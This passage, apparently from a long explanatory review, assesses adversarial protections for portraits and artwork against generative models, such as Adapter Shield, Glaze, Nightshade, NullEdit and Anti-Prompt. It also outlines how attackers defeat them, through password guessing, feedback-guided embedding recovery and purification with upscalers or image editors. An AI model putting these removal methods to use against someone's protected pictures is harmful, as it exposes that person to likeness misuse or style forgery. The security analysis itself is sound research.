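where IE_i is the i-th encoder and E_enc,i is the encrypted embedding for that encoder. In every round, the software also applies simulated image processing before it checks the result, so that the change survives ordinary handling.

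The process stops when the similarity to the encrypted embedding passes 0.75 for a face or 0.65 for a painting. Most pictures reach the threshold without using the whole pixel budget. With two encoders, the process takes about 40 seconds for a face and eight minutes for a painting on a computer with high-end consumer graphics cards.

### One portrait and three people

Suppose Bob wants to protect a portrait against two face generators. He picks a password, encrypts the embedding for each generator's encoder, and lets the software adjust the pixels. He then posts the result and sends Alice the password and the decryptor.

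Eva saves the portrait and gives it to one of the generators with a prompt such as "a man in a garden". The encoder returns an embedding close to E_enc, and the generator draws the face that embedding describes. The resulting picture shows a man in a garden who isn't Bob, and sometimes his face is malformed.

Alice downloads the same file and runs the same encoder. Her software passes the embedding through the decryptor with the password before sending it to the generator. The generator then receives an embedding close to Bob's original and draws Bob. Alice needs a version of the generator that lets her insert this step, because standard software goes straight from the picture to the result.

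There is a gap in this account. The published portrait's embedding only has to reach a similarity of 0.75 with E_enc, an angle of about 41 degrees. If e is the embedding that Alice's encoder returns, and both it and E_enc have length 1, then at the threshold

e = 0.75 · E_enc + 0.66 · r

where r is an unwanted part at right angles to E_enc. The decryptor learned from exact encrypted embeddings, without r, so its accuracy in training doesn't show how well it copes with a published picture.

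### What the protection does to Eva's results

Jia and colleagues tested 200 faces from the FFHQ collection and 50 paintings from WikiArt that the networks hadn't seen in training. For faces they used IP-Adapter FaceID, which runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and InstantID, which runs on the larger SDXL. Both rely on versions of ArcFace, a face-recognition network. For paintings they used IP-Adapter and IP-Adapter Plus, which take their embeddings from different layers of CLIP.

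The first four columns of numbers show similarity to the original, so lower values mean better protection. The last column gives the PSNR of the protected pictures, for faces and then for paintings.

| Defence | FaceID | InstantID | IP-Adapter | IP-Adapter Plus | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Not applicable |
| Pretender | 0.869 | 0.872 | 0.816 | 0.739 | 30.1 / 30.1 |
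| Adv-DM | 0.898 | 0.909 | 0.844 | 0.754 | 29.4 / 28.1 |
| ACE | 0.930 | 0.935 | 0.792 | 0.724 | 27.0 / 26.7 |
| CAAT | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.847 | 0.733 | 32.1 / 32.6 |
| Adapter Shield, one encoder | 0.051 | −0.011 | 0.016 | 0.239 | 30.0–30.3 / 29.0–30.6 |
| Adapter Shield, both encoders | 0.142 | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.271 | 32.1 / 30.8 |

Adapter Shield moves the embeddings much further than the other four defences do, with a similar loss of picture quality. But those were built to disrupt fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a generator on several pictures, so their poor results here are unsurprising. Jia and colleagues discuss an earlier defence aimed at the same kind of face generator but leave it out of the comparison.

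The face scores probably compare the embeddings of the protected and original pictures, rather than the generated face with the original as the caption says. The single-encoder scores of 0.051 and −0.011 appear again in a later table as the similarity between those embeddings. The score without protection is also exactly 1.0, although no generator copies a face perfectly. The scores therefore seem to show how far the protection misled the encoder, and readers have to judge the generated faces mainly from samples.

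When both encoders were targeted, 7% of the faces generated with FaceID and 19% of those generated with InstantID were abnormal, for example with distorted patterns or something covering the face. Eva will therefore usually get a normal-looking face, and the low similarity of the embeddings suggests it will be somebody else's.

A PSNR of 32.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 6 brightness levels, and 30.8 to about 7. Errors of that size may leave a faint pattern on smooth skin or a plain background. The face tests used aligned pictures of 112 by 112 pixels, about the size of a thumbnail. Bob would want to publish a larger picture, which Eva's software would crop, rotate and shrink before encoding. Those steps could weaken the alteration, although this is an inference.

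### Encoders that Bob didn't plan for

Bob has to choose which encoders to target in advance, while Eva can choose hers later. When the software targeted only one of the two face encoders, the similarity was 0.02 for that encoder and 0.29 for the other. For paintings, the figures were 0.13 and 0.51. The "unseen" encoders were closely related to the targeted ones, either another ArcFace model or another layer of CLIP. The similarity could be higher for an unrelated encoder.

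*Adversarial Attacks for Good*, an independent survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), classifies Adapter Shield as a "white-box" defence, meaning one built and tested with full access to the target model. Although full access provides a useful worst-case test of an attack, it makes testing a defence easier than real use, where Bob can seldom inspect the service that will process his picture.

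The supplement by Jia and colleagues adds tests on adapters for two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which both use the image encoder SigLIP. The similarity fell to 0.11 and 0.16, at a PSNR of 31.5. The method can therefore be rebuilt for a newer encoder, but these tests don't show that a portrait already protected against ArcFace would also be protected against SigLIP.

### Noise, blur and compression

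Eva may process the picture before she uses it. Jia and colleagues applied three mild operations: noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 brightness levels, a slight blur, and JPEG compression at 90% quality. The table shows the similarity between the picture's embeddings before and after processing.

| Processing | FaceID | InstantID | IP-Adapter | IP-Adapter Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 | −0.011 | 0.011 | 0.252 |
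| Noise | 0.168 | 0.174 | 0.185 | 0.386 |
| Blur | 0.141 | 0.129 | 0.055 | 0.289 |
| JPEG | 0.368 | 0.388 | 0.687 | 0.668 |

The protection mostly survives noise and blur, which the software simulated while adjusting the pixels. JPEG compression weakens it much more. For paintings, compression leaves the protected picture's embedding almost as close to the original's as the weaker defences did. Eva might not have to compress the picture herself, because many websites compress uploads automatically. Purification tools made to remove such alterations would be a harder test.

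The face scores in the first row exactly match those of the single-encoder version. Bob would be more likely to use the version that targets both encoders, which may react differently.

Compression could also hinder Alice, because it moves the picture's embedding towards the original and presumably away from the encrypted one her decryptor is designed for. With a painting, she might get a better result without the decryptor. Nobody has reported a test of this.

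### Recovery with the right password

Jia and colleagues measured how closely the encrypted and decrypted embeddings matched the originals.

| Generator | Encrypted | Decrypted with the right password | Two results encrypted with different passwords | Two results decrypted with different random passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceID | −0.032 | 0.993 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| InstantID | −0.054 | 0.973 | 0.059 | 0.097 |
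| IP-Adapter | −0.024 | 0.931 | 0.051 | 0.123 |
| IP-Adapter Plus | −0.007 | 0.922 | 0.112 | 0.061 |

The last two columns compare the results with each other, so low values mean that different passwords produce different embeddings. With the right password, recovery is close but not exact. In the supplement, the scores were 0.931 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.938 for Flux.

Jia and colleagues describe the recovery scores as similarities between decrypted and original embeddings. They don't specify whether the decryptor received the exact E_enc or the approximate version that an encoder extracts from the published picture. Alice has only the picture, so scores based on the exact E_enc would not measure how well she can recover the original embedding.

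A related method, RiDDLE, performed much worse in a later test than in its developers' own, which is a reason for caution. In their own evaluation, Li and colleagues found that face-recognition software identified more than 99% of the faces that RiDDLE restored. Labarbarie, Itier and Puech (2025), in *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models*, tested RiDDLE again using only the anonymised picture and the right password. Three recognition networks matched fewer than 1% of the restored faces to the right person. The rate rose to between 21% and 34% when RiDDLE received extra data saved during anonymisation.

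Labarbarie and colleagues found a similar problem with iFADIT, another password-based method. *iFADIT* (2025) reports a similarity of 0.954 between restored and original faces for one version of the method, but they measured between 0.12 and 0.29, no higher than for the anonymised faces. The test conditions may account for some of the difference. Adapter Shield works differently and may recover better, but a fair test of it would start from the file that Alice downloads.

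### When Eva has the decryptor

If Eva obtains the decryptor, she can guess passwords on her own computer, where nobody can lock her out.

Jia and colleagues tried random passwords and counted an attempt as successful if the decrypted embedding had a similarity of at least 0.8 with the original. The success rate was 1.5% for faces and 5% for paintings, compared with zero without the two diversity losses. They consider the increase a slight risk, worth accepting for more varied results.

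These rates are very high for a password. If each guess had an independent 1.5% chance of success, Eva would have a 95% chance of succeeding within 199 guesses, or about 33 minutes at ten seconds each. A painting would take her less time. She can recognise success by looking, because the published portrait shows Bob's face.

A random guess at the password works about as often as it would against a 6-bit key for faces, or a key of just over 4 bits for paintings, even though the password's 512 numbers take up 8,192 bits when stored at 16 bits each.

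The guesses may not be independent. An average of 1.5% could mean that a few passwords unlock each face, or that many passwords unlock a few faces and almost none unlock the rest. In the second case, most of Bob's portraits would be safer than average, but some would have almost no protection. The threshold of 0.8 may also be too strict, since Eva could be satisfied with a weaker likeness.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues count the random-password test as "limited adaptive evidence", meaning limited evidence about attackers who know how the defence works. They classify the authentication design as a laboratory prototype.

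### Following feedback instead of guessing

Research on face-recognition logins shows how much an attacker can gain from feedback on each guess. Such a system stores a user's face embedding f and accepts a login if a new embedding q is similar enough. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, study an attacker who can submit any q but can't read f, because encryption protects it. If the system reveals the cosine similarity of vectors of length 1, every attempt gives a linear equation:

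c = f · q

With 512 unknown numbers in f, 512 independent attempts are enough to solve for all of them.

The attack still works when the system only answers yes or no. The attacker first tries faces until the system accepts one by mistake, then moves away from that point in a random direction and repeatedly halves the interval between an accepted vector and a rejected one. This locates the boundary, where f · q equals the acceptance threshold. After 512 boundary points, the attacker can again solve for f. If the system wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 and each boundary point takes 20 halvings, the total is about

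1,000 + 20 × 512 = 11,240 attempts

Rahimi and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on face embeddings to cut the number of attempts by more than 80%.

These equations don't apply directly to Adapter Shield. In a login system, the accepted vectors form a simple cone around the stored one, whereas nobody knows the shape of the set of passwords that unlock a portrait. But Eva, unlike the login attacker, holds the decryptor, so she can calculate how a small change in each of the password's 512 numbers affects the output.

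### Would a nearly correct password work?

The decryptor consists of attention and fully connected layers, which respond smoothly to their inputs. For a small error Δ in the password,

Dec(e, P + Δ) ≈ Dec(e, P) + J · Δ

where the matrix J describes how strongly the output reacts to each number. A near-miss password that is close enough must therefore partly work. How close it has to be is an open question, and the answer decides whether Eva can find the right password by gradual improvement.

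Random guesses can't show whether passwords close to Bob's also work, because almost none of them are close. If the passwords come from a normal distribution, two random ones are nearly at right angles, with a cosine typically about 0.04 above or below zero. Only about three in a million would have a cosine above 0.2 with Bob's password. The 1.5% that unlocked faces were therefore almost certainly not close to his. This suggests that many scattered passwords work, in addition to any that work because they are close.

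The training doesn't ensure that nearly correct passwords fail either, because L_wrg uses only random wrong passwords. The researchers could easily test this by rotating the right password by 5, 10, 20 and 40 degrees and reporting the similarity at each angle.

In the nearest published test, Labarbarie and colleagues changed one bit of the key. They report that this completely stopped recovery for both RiDDLE and their own method, which is evidence against partial success. But a RiDDLE password is a vector, and changing one bit can leave that vector almost the same or replace it entirely, depending on how the bits determine it.

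### Where Eva's feedback could come from

To improve her guesses step by step, Eva needs a way to score each password without knowing Bob's original embedding. The attacks below are inferences from the design, and nobody appears to have tried them on Adapter Shield.

She could test passwords against the published portrait itself. For each one, she would generate a face and compare it with the portrait, using a recognition network that the alteration doesn't mislead. She would then adjust the password to raise the similarity score. She could also skip the decryptor and adjust the embedding directly, since the generator accepts any 512 numbers.

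An older, unprotected copy of one picture would help her more. Suppose Bob posted a portrait before he started using Adapter Shield, and later replaced it with a protected version. Eva can compute the original embedding E_1 from the old copy and the altered embedding e_1 from the new one, then search for

P* = the password that maximises cos(Dec(e_1, P*), E_1)

She doesn't need a password for that portrait, because she already has a clean copy. But if Bob used the same password for all his pictures, P* might unlock the others. With only one pair, she might find a password that works only for that portrait, but more pairs would narrow the choice.

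Work on cancellable biometrics supports part of this reasoning. These systems let an operator replace stolen face or fingerprint data with a newly transformed version. *A Genetic Algorithm Enabled Similarity-Based Attack on Cancellable Biometrics* (2019) and *Interpretable security analysis of cancellable biometrics using constrained-optimized similarity-based attack* (2020) both describe searches that exploit transformations that keep similar inputs similar. Adapter Shield's diversity losses are meant to break up this similarity, so these attacks may work less well against it.

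A search can also find a false solution. In *Cancellable Template Design for Privacy-Preserving EEG Biometric Authentication Systems* (2022), a study of logins that use brain signals, a guided search got past the check, but the features it found had a similarity of only 0.193 to the real ones. Eva could likewise find a password that satisfies her scoring network but doesn't produce Bob's face. She would notice when she looked at the picture, and could start again from another random password.

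### How this differs from a cipher

Adapter Shield uses the vocabulary of encryption, but its guarantee is much weaker than that of a standard cipher such as AES.

| Question | Standard cipher with a 128-bit key | Adapter Shield |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a random guess work? | Once in 2¹²⁸ | 1.5% for faces, 5% for paintings (measured) |
| What does a nearly correct key give? | Unrelated data | A partial recovery if it is close enough (inferred) |
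| Does a known original help find the key? | Not in any practical way | It gives a search something to aim at (inferred) |
| How exact is recovery? | Exact | Similarity of 0.92 to 0.99 (measured) |
| What can a stranger see? | Apparently random data | The whole picture |

Cryptographers have also spent decades publicly trying to break AES. The evidence that Adapter Shield's decryptor is secure is that its losses became small in training and most random passwords failed.

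Bob couldn't replace the encryptor with AES, because a standard cipher needs every bit of the encrypted data to be right, and the published picture reproduces the encrypted embedding only approximately. He needs a method that tolerates errors in the embedding but not in the key.

Labarbarie and colleagues separate those two requirements. Their method anonymises a face by converting the picture into noise and flipping the signs of some of the noise values. A 128-bit key seeds a pseudo-random number generator, whose output determines which signs are flipped. If the generator is cryptographically strong, a key with one wrong bit gives an unrelated pattern of flips, but a small error in the noise stays small after the signs are flipped back.

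The same approach might work for embeddings. If Bob flipped the signs of E with a secret list, and his published picture reached a similarity of 0.75 with the result, Alice would recover an embedding with a similarity of 0.75 to E. That is lower than the scores Jia and colleagues report, but guessing the 128-bit key would be infeasible. Bob would need a new list for every picture, because anyone who had one original could work out most of the signs. Eva could also ignore the key and search for the signs directly, using the visible portrait to guide the search.

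Bob may not need a password for a single portrait, because if he can send Alice a password privately, he can send her the unaltered portrait the same way. A password saves him effort when he publishes hundreds of pictures, since one small file covers them all. But reusing it would also let one old, unprotected copy endanger the rest.

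## Removing the protection from a published picture

Eva can attack Bob's protected portrait without the password, the decryptor or any knowledge of how he altered it. If she removes the alteration, a generator can draw Bob from the cleaned picture without the password.

Bob also has to act first. He can't change the copy that Eva saves, so she can wait for a better cleaning tool or a different encoder. His alteration has to withstand every tool that appears while the portrait is still worth misusing.

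The portrait must also still look like Bob, so the file contains everything that a friend would recognise. An encoder that responds to pictures more as people do should be able to extract it too. Some alterations may still work, because future encoders may have weaknesses that human vision lacks. But the protection depends on a fault in particular encoders, which later ones may not share.

### Tests of three tools for artists

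Artists already use such alterations against style mimicry, in which a forger fine-tunes a generator on an artist's pictures to make new ones in the same style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested three tools, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, none of which uses a password. Glaze and Mist change the latent that the autoencoder produces from the picture so that it suggests a different style, while Anti-DreamBooth increases the denoising network's errors.

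The team chose five historical and five contemporary artists and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each. They then generated pictures for ten prompts. Five online workers compared each one with a picture from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work, judging quality and style separately. The forger's success rate for an artist is

success rate = judgements that favour the picture made from protected art / (10 prompts × 5 judges)

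A rate of 50% means that the protection made no difference, and a rate near zero means that it worked very well.

Hönig and colleagues tried four ways of cleaning the pictures before training. Three used ordinary image processing. The fourth was more complex and needed access to a model's weights, but had no significant advantage. The most successful method used an upscaling program and had a median success rate above 40% against every tool.

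Glaze often failed even when nobody tried to remove it. Its protection depended on which fine-tuning script the forger used, and the artist cannot control that. With a common script instead of the one Glaze's makers had used, judges preferred the picture made from protected art 30% of the time, while the makers' own results implied a rate of at most 10%.

Glaze's makers had criticised an earlier cleaning method, IMPRESS, for working poorly on artists who weren't famous enough to be in the model's training data. Hönig and colleagues found little such difference with upscaling, which succeeded 42.2% of the time for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones.

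The results behind these averages varied widely between artists. Forgers did worst with artists whose style the model copied badly even from unprotected pictures, so a low success rate doesn't always show that the protection worked. The judges weren't artists, because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to take part. But an artist can still lose a sale if a buyer can't tell a forgery from the artist's own work.

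Updated versions of Glaze and Mist also failed against these methods. Glaze's makers then released version 2.1 to resist them, and argued that cleaning reduces picture quality. *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results for a removal tool trained on that version. Version 2.1 also can't protect older pictures that other people have already copied.

### Learning the pattern

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, exploit the fact that anyone can run the protection tools. An attacker can protect their own pictures, collect as many examples as they need, and train a network to recognise the pattern that a tool leaves behind. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the final step as a subtraction:

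cleaned picture = protected picture − δ̂

where δ̂ is the network's estimate of the alteration.

Foerster and colleagues tested LightShed against several protections, including Glaze and Nightshade, neither of which uses a password. Nightshade alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns false associations between words and images. LightShed detected 99.98% of the Nightshade pictures, with no false alarms on unaltered ones. These figures measure only detection, not how much of the alteration remains after LightShed cleans a picture.

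A password might make this kind of attack harder, because different passwords would produce different alterations of the same picture. But an attacker with the protection software could make examples with thousands of random passwords and look for what the alterations have in common. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Ordinary image editors as cleaning tools

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, used general image-to-image models instead of specialised tools. They gave the models protected pictures and a short written instruction to remove noise, but no information about the protection. Four of the models were open, ranging from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1. The fifth was OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which they used only on some of the harder pictures.

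The eight case studies cover six protections, none of which lets a password holder restore normal use. The table gives results for five of the protections, with FLUX.1 as the cleaning tool.

| Protection and purpose | What the test counts | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against face manipulation | Reconstructed faces that match the person | 0% | 76.1% |
| Mist, against style mimicry | Generated pictures with Van Gogh among the top three style matches | 1.3% | 74.6% |
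| SIREN, for tracing unauthorised training | Generated pictures traced to the protected set | 100% | 1.6% |
| PRC, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 25.8% |
| VINE, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% |

The UnGANable result is the most relevant to Bob, because that tool is also meant to stop software from extracting a person's identity from a portrait. Cleaning the faces reduced their quality by almost nothing, with a PSNR against the originals of 31.6 decibels, compared with 32.4 for the protected versions. Simple smoothing alone restored 63% of the identities, which suggests that UnGANable was fairly easy to defeat.

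The evidence on Mist is weaker. It comes from only 19 paintings, and Van Gogh was the best style match for 4.1% of the generated pictures. The comparison includes no model trained on unprotected paintings, so it doesn't show how much of the protection survived.

PRC is the closest of the six to a keyed control, because it hides a cryptographic pseudo-random pattern in the latent. FLUX.1 had no access to the pattern but still made most of the watermarks undetectable. An alteration that depends on Bob's password could fail in the same way, since Eva doesn't have to read it to disrupt it.

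VINE resisted FLUX.1 better. It places its watermark in the low frequencies, the broad variations in brightness and colour that image models tend to preserve. But much of the pattern lay near the edges of the picture, and trimming 0.7% of the image reduced detection to 6.6%. Pleimling and colleagues consider low frequencies promising for future protections if designers can avoid this flaw.

They reported the result from the best of eight written instructions for each test. This is reasonable for a portrait, because Eva can compare the results by eye, but somebody removing a watermark may have no detector to check which attempt worked. More capable models generally removed protection better, with some exceptions. The older SDXL removed every PRC watermark but changed the pictures more than FLUX.1 did.

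Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make two protections survive cleaning by building the cleaning model into the process that creates the alteration. Both attempts failed. Specialists in protection might do better, but training against a known cleaning tool doesn't seem to be enough.

None of these studies tested Adapter Shield. The change it makes to a picture is about as visible as UnGANable's, and ordinary JPEG compression weakens it, so the removal methods they tested would probably make it less effective, though how much is unknown.

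### NullEdit and edits that change nothing

Glaze and Nightshade take effect when somebody trains a model on the protected pictures. Many newer editors can change a single photograph from a typed instruction, without being trained on it. *NullEdit* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) protects pictures against two such editors, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. If Eva asks for a beard on Bob's protected portrait, the editor should return the portrait without one.

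Both editors process the picture along two routes. An autoencoder supplies the picture's appearance, while a vision-language model combines the picture with the instruction to determine what should change. NullEdit targets the second route and is designed to leave the first unaffected.

Let x be the original picture, x′ the protected one, p an instruction and p₀ an instruction to change nothing. If h is the vision-language model's output, the software adjusts the pixels to minimise

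L = Sim(h(x′, p), h(x, p)) − λ · Sim(h(x′, p), h(x, p₀))

where Sim is the average cosine similarity between corresponding vectors. The first term moves the output away from what the instruction would normally produce, and the second moves it towards "change nothing". The balance is delicate. With λ below 1 in the tests, a face detector found no face in more than 93% of the results, while with λ above 1 many edits went through. Huang and colleagues use a value near 1.

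Bob can't know what Eva will type, so the software averages its adjustments over eight instructions, such as adding glasses or moving the person to a beach. On four other, similar instructions, including ones involving a hat and a city street, NullEdit kept 91% of its effect with one editor and 95% with the other. Violent and sexual edits appear in sample pictures but not among the twelve scored instructions.

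The table shows results for 50 celebrity portraits. An automated judge scored how well each editor followed the instruction, so a lower score is better for Bob. SSIM measures how similar the editor's output is to the source picture.

| Editor | Instruction score, unprotected | Instruction score, protected | SSIM, unprotected | SSIM, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step1X-Edit | 0.592 | −1.218 | 0.748 | 0.780 |
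| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.964 | −0.897 | 0.733 | 0.576 |

NullEdit blocked edits much better than the three other defences in the comparison. But if an edit changed nothing, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the output and the source should be close to 1. With Qwen-Image-Edit, the output of a blocked edit was less similar to the source than the output of a successful edit to an unprotected picture, and the face detector found no face in 7.5% of the protected results.

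In their main results, Huang and colleagues report no test of an attacker who knows about NullEdit or cleans the picture first. They also don't report whether a picture protected against one editor resists the other. An editor that takes in the picture without the targeted vision-language model might be unaffected. The generator also redraws the portrait it returns, which may remove the protective alteration and could let a second edit succeed.

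### Anti-Prompt and broken videos

Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) noticed that several models that turn a photograph into a short video produce distorted, unstable results when the user leaves the prompt empty. In *Anti-Prompt*, they try to cause the same failure by altering the photograph to weaken the model's attention to any prompt.

The software adjusts the pixels, by at most 8 levels out of 255, to minimise

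L = L_text + λ₁ · L_visual + λ₂ · L_encoder

L_text measures how strongly the words influence the video inside the network. L_visual falls as connections among the visual parts grow stronger, which reduces the words' share of the influence. L_encoder pushes the picture's latent towards that of a black image.

Song and colleagues tested two models, CogVideoX and LTX-Video, on 355 pictures. A vision-language model rated each video from 1 to 5 for how well it preserved the subject, its structure and natural motion, and avoided visual defects. Lower averages mean stronger protection.

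| Picture given to the video model | CogVideoX | LTX-Video |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 4.58 | 4.13 |
| Protected against the same model | 3.25 | 3.12 |
| Protected against the other model | 4.15 | 3.25 |
| Protected, then cropped and resized | 4.05 | 3.08 |
| Protected, then compressed as a JPEG | 4.01 | 2.80 |
| Protected, then cleaned with ADVClean | 4.00 | 3.62 |

Thirty people from the computer-vision community also compared videos made from unprotected pictures, pictures protected by Anti-Prompt and pictures protected by an earlier method. They chose the Anti-Prompt video as the worst 79% of the time. However, the score for preserving the subject fell only from 4.86 to 4.37 on CogVideoX, so the person usually remains recognisable and the video could still humiliate them.

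Protection transferred well from CogVideoX to LTX-Video but poorly in the other direction, so an owner can't assume that a picture protected against one model is protected against another.

On CogVideoX, each kind of processing reversed more than half of the drop in score. The LTX-Video results are harder to interpret. JPEG compression made those videos even worse than protection alone did, so the compression itself must have damaged them. Without scores for unprotected pictures compressed in the same way, there is no way to tell how much of the protection survived.

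All three are general-purpose operations, and Song and colleagues didn't test a cleaning method designed specifically for Anti-Prompt. They acknowledge that the protection works less well when the video needs little movement, and that it can spoil authorised uses of the picture. Anti-Prompt has no password that would let Alice make a normal video.

### Whether removable protection is useless

Hönig and colleagues conclude that these alterations can't reliably protect artists and urge people to develop other measures. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) similarly describes Glaze and Nightshade as giving artists "only a false sense of protection". In an article from the University of Cambridge, Foerster calls for "more resilient, artist-centred protection strategies".

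*Nightshade* (2023) aims more modestly to discourage companies from ignoring artists' requests not to train on their work. Its makers point out that a detector would have to process millions or billions of pictures. Even perfect detection could help the artist, because a company that discards every Nightshade picture does not train on them. LightShed weakens this argument because it lets the company clean the pictures and keep them.

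The computing time needed to check and clean pictures may not deter a large company. If each picture took one second, a billion would take about 32 years on one graphics card but only 12 days on a thousand. An individual forger needs far fewer pictures; Hönig and colleagues used 18 per artist.

Protection that can be removed can still prevent some misuse, because not everyone who would misuse a picture will remove its protection first. A teenager who asks an app to alter a classmate's photograph may lose interest when nothing happens. Others will try a second app, so it matters whether the protection works on more than one editor, even when nobody tries to remove it. Removal is also getting easier. LightShed's website offers its code only to researchers who ask for it, but Pleimling and colleagues needed only an ordinary image model and a written instruction.

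On the other side, Hönig and colleagues warn that a weak tool can leave artists worse off than no tool if it persuades them to publish work they would otherwise have kept private. Suppose protection deters a fraction d of misuse, and the total misuse is proportional to the number of pictures online. The owner is better off only if

pictures published with protection / pictures published without it < 1 / (1 − d)

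If d is 30%, the benefit disappears once the owner publishes about 43% more pictures. Nobody has measured either number. The proportionality is also only a rough guide, because one portrait may be enough to copy a face, and one more painting helps a forger little when the artist already has hundreds online.

Both sides can therefore be right, depending on who owns the picture. An artist who has to show work online to find customers loses some picture quality and a little time by protecting it, and may discourage a few casual copiers. Someone who posts a private photograph only because a tool promises to protect it takes a much larger risk. Hönig and colleagues note that existing tools give artists no way to check how vulnerable their own work is.
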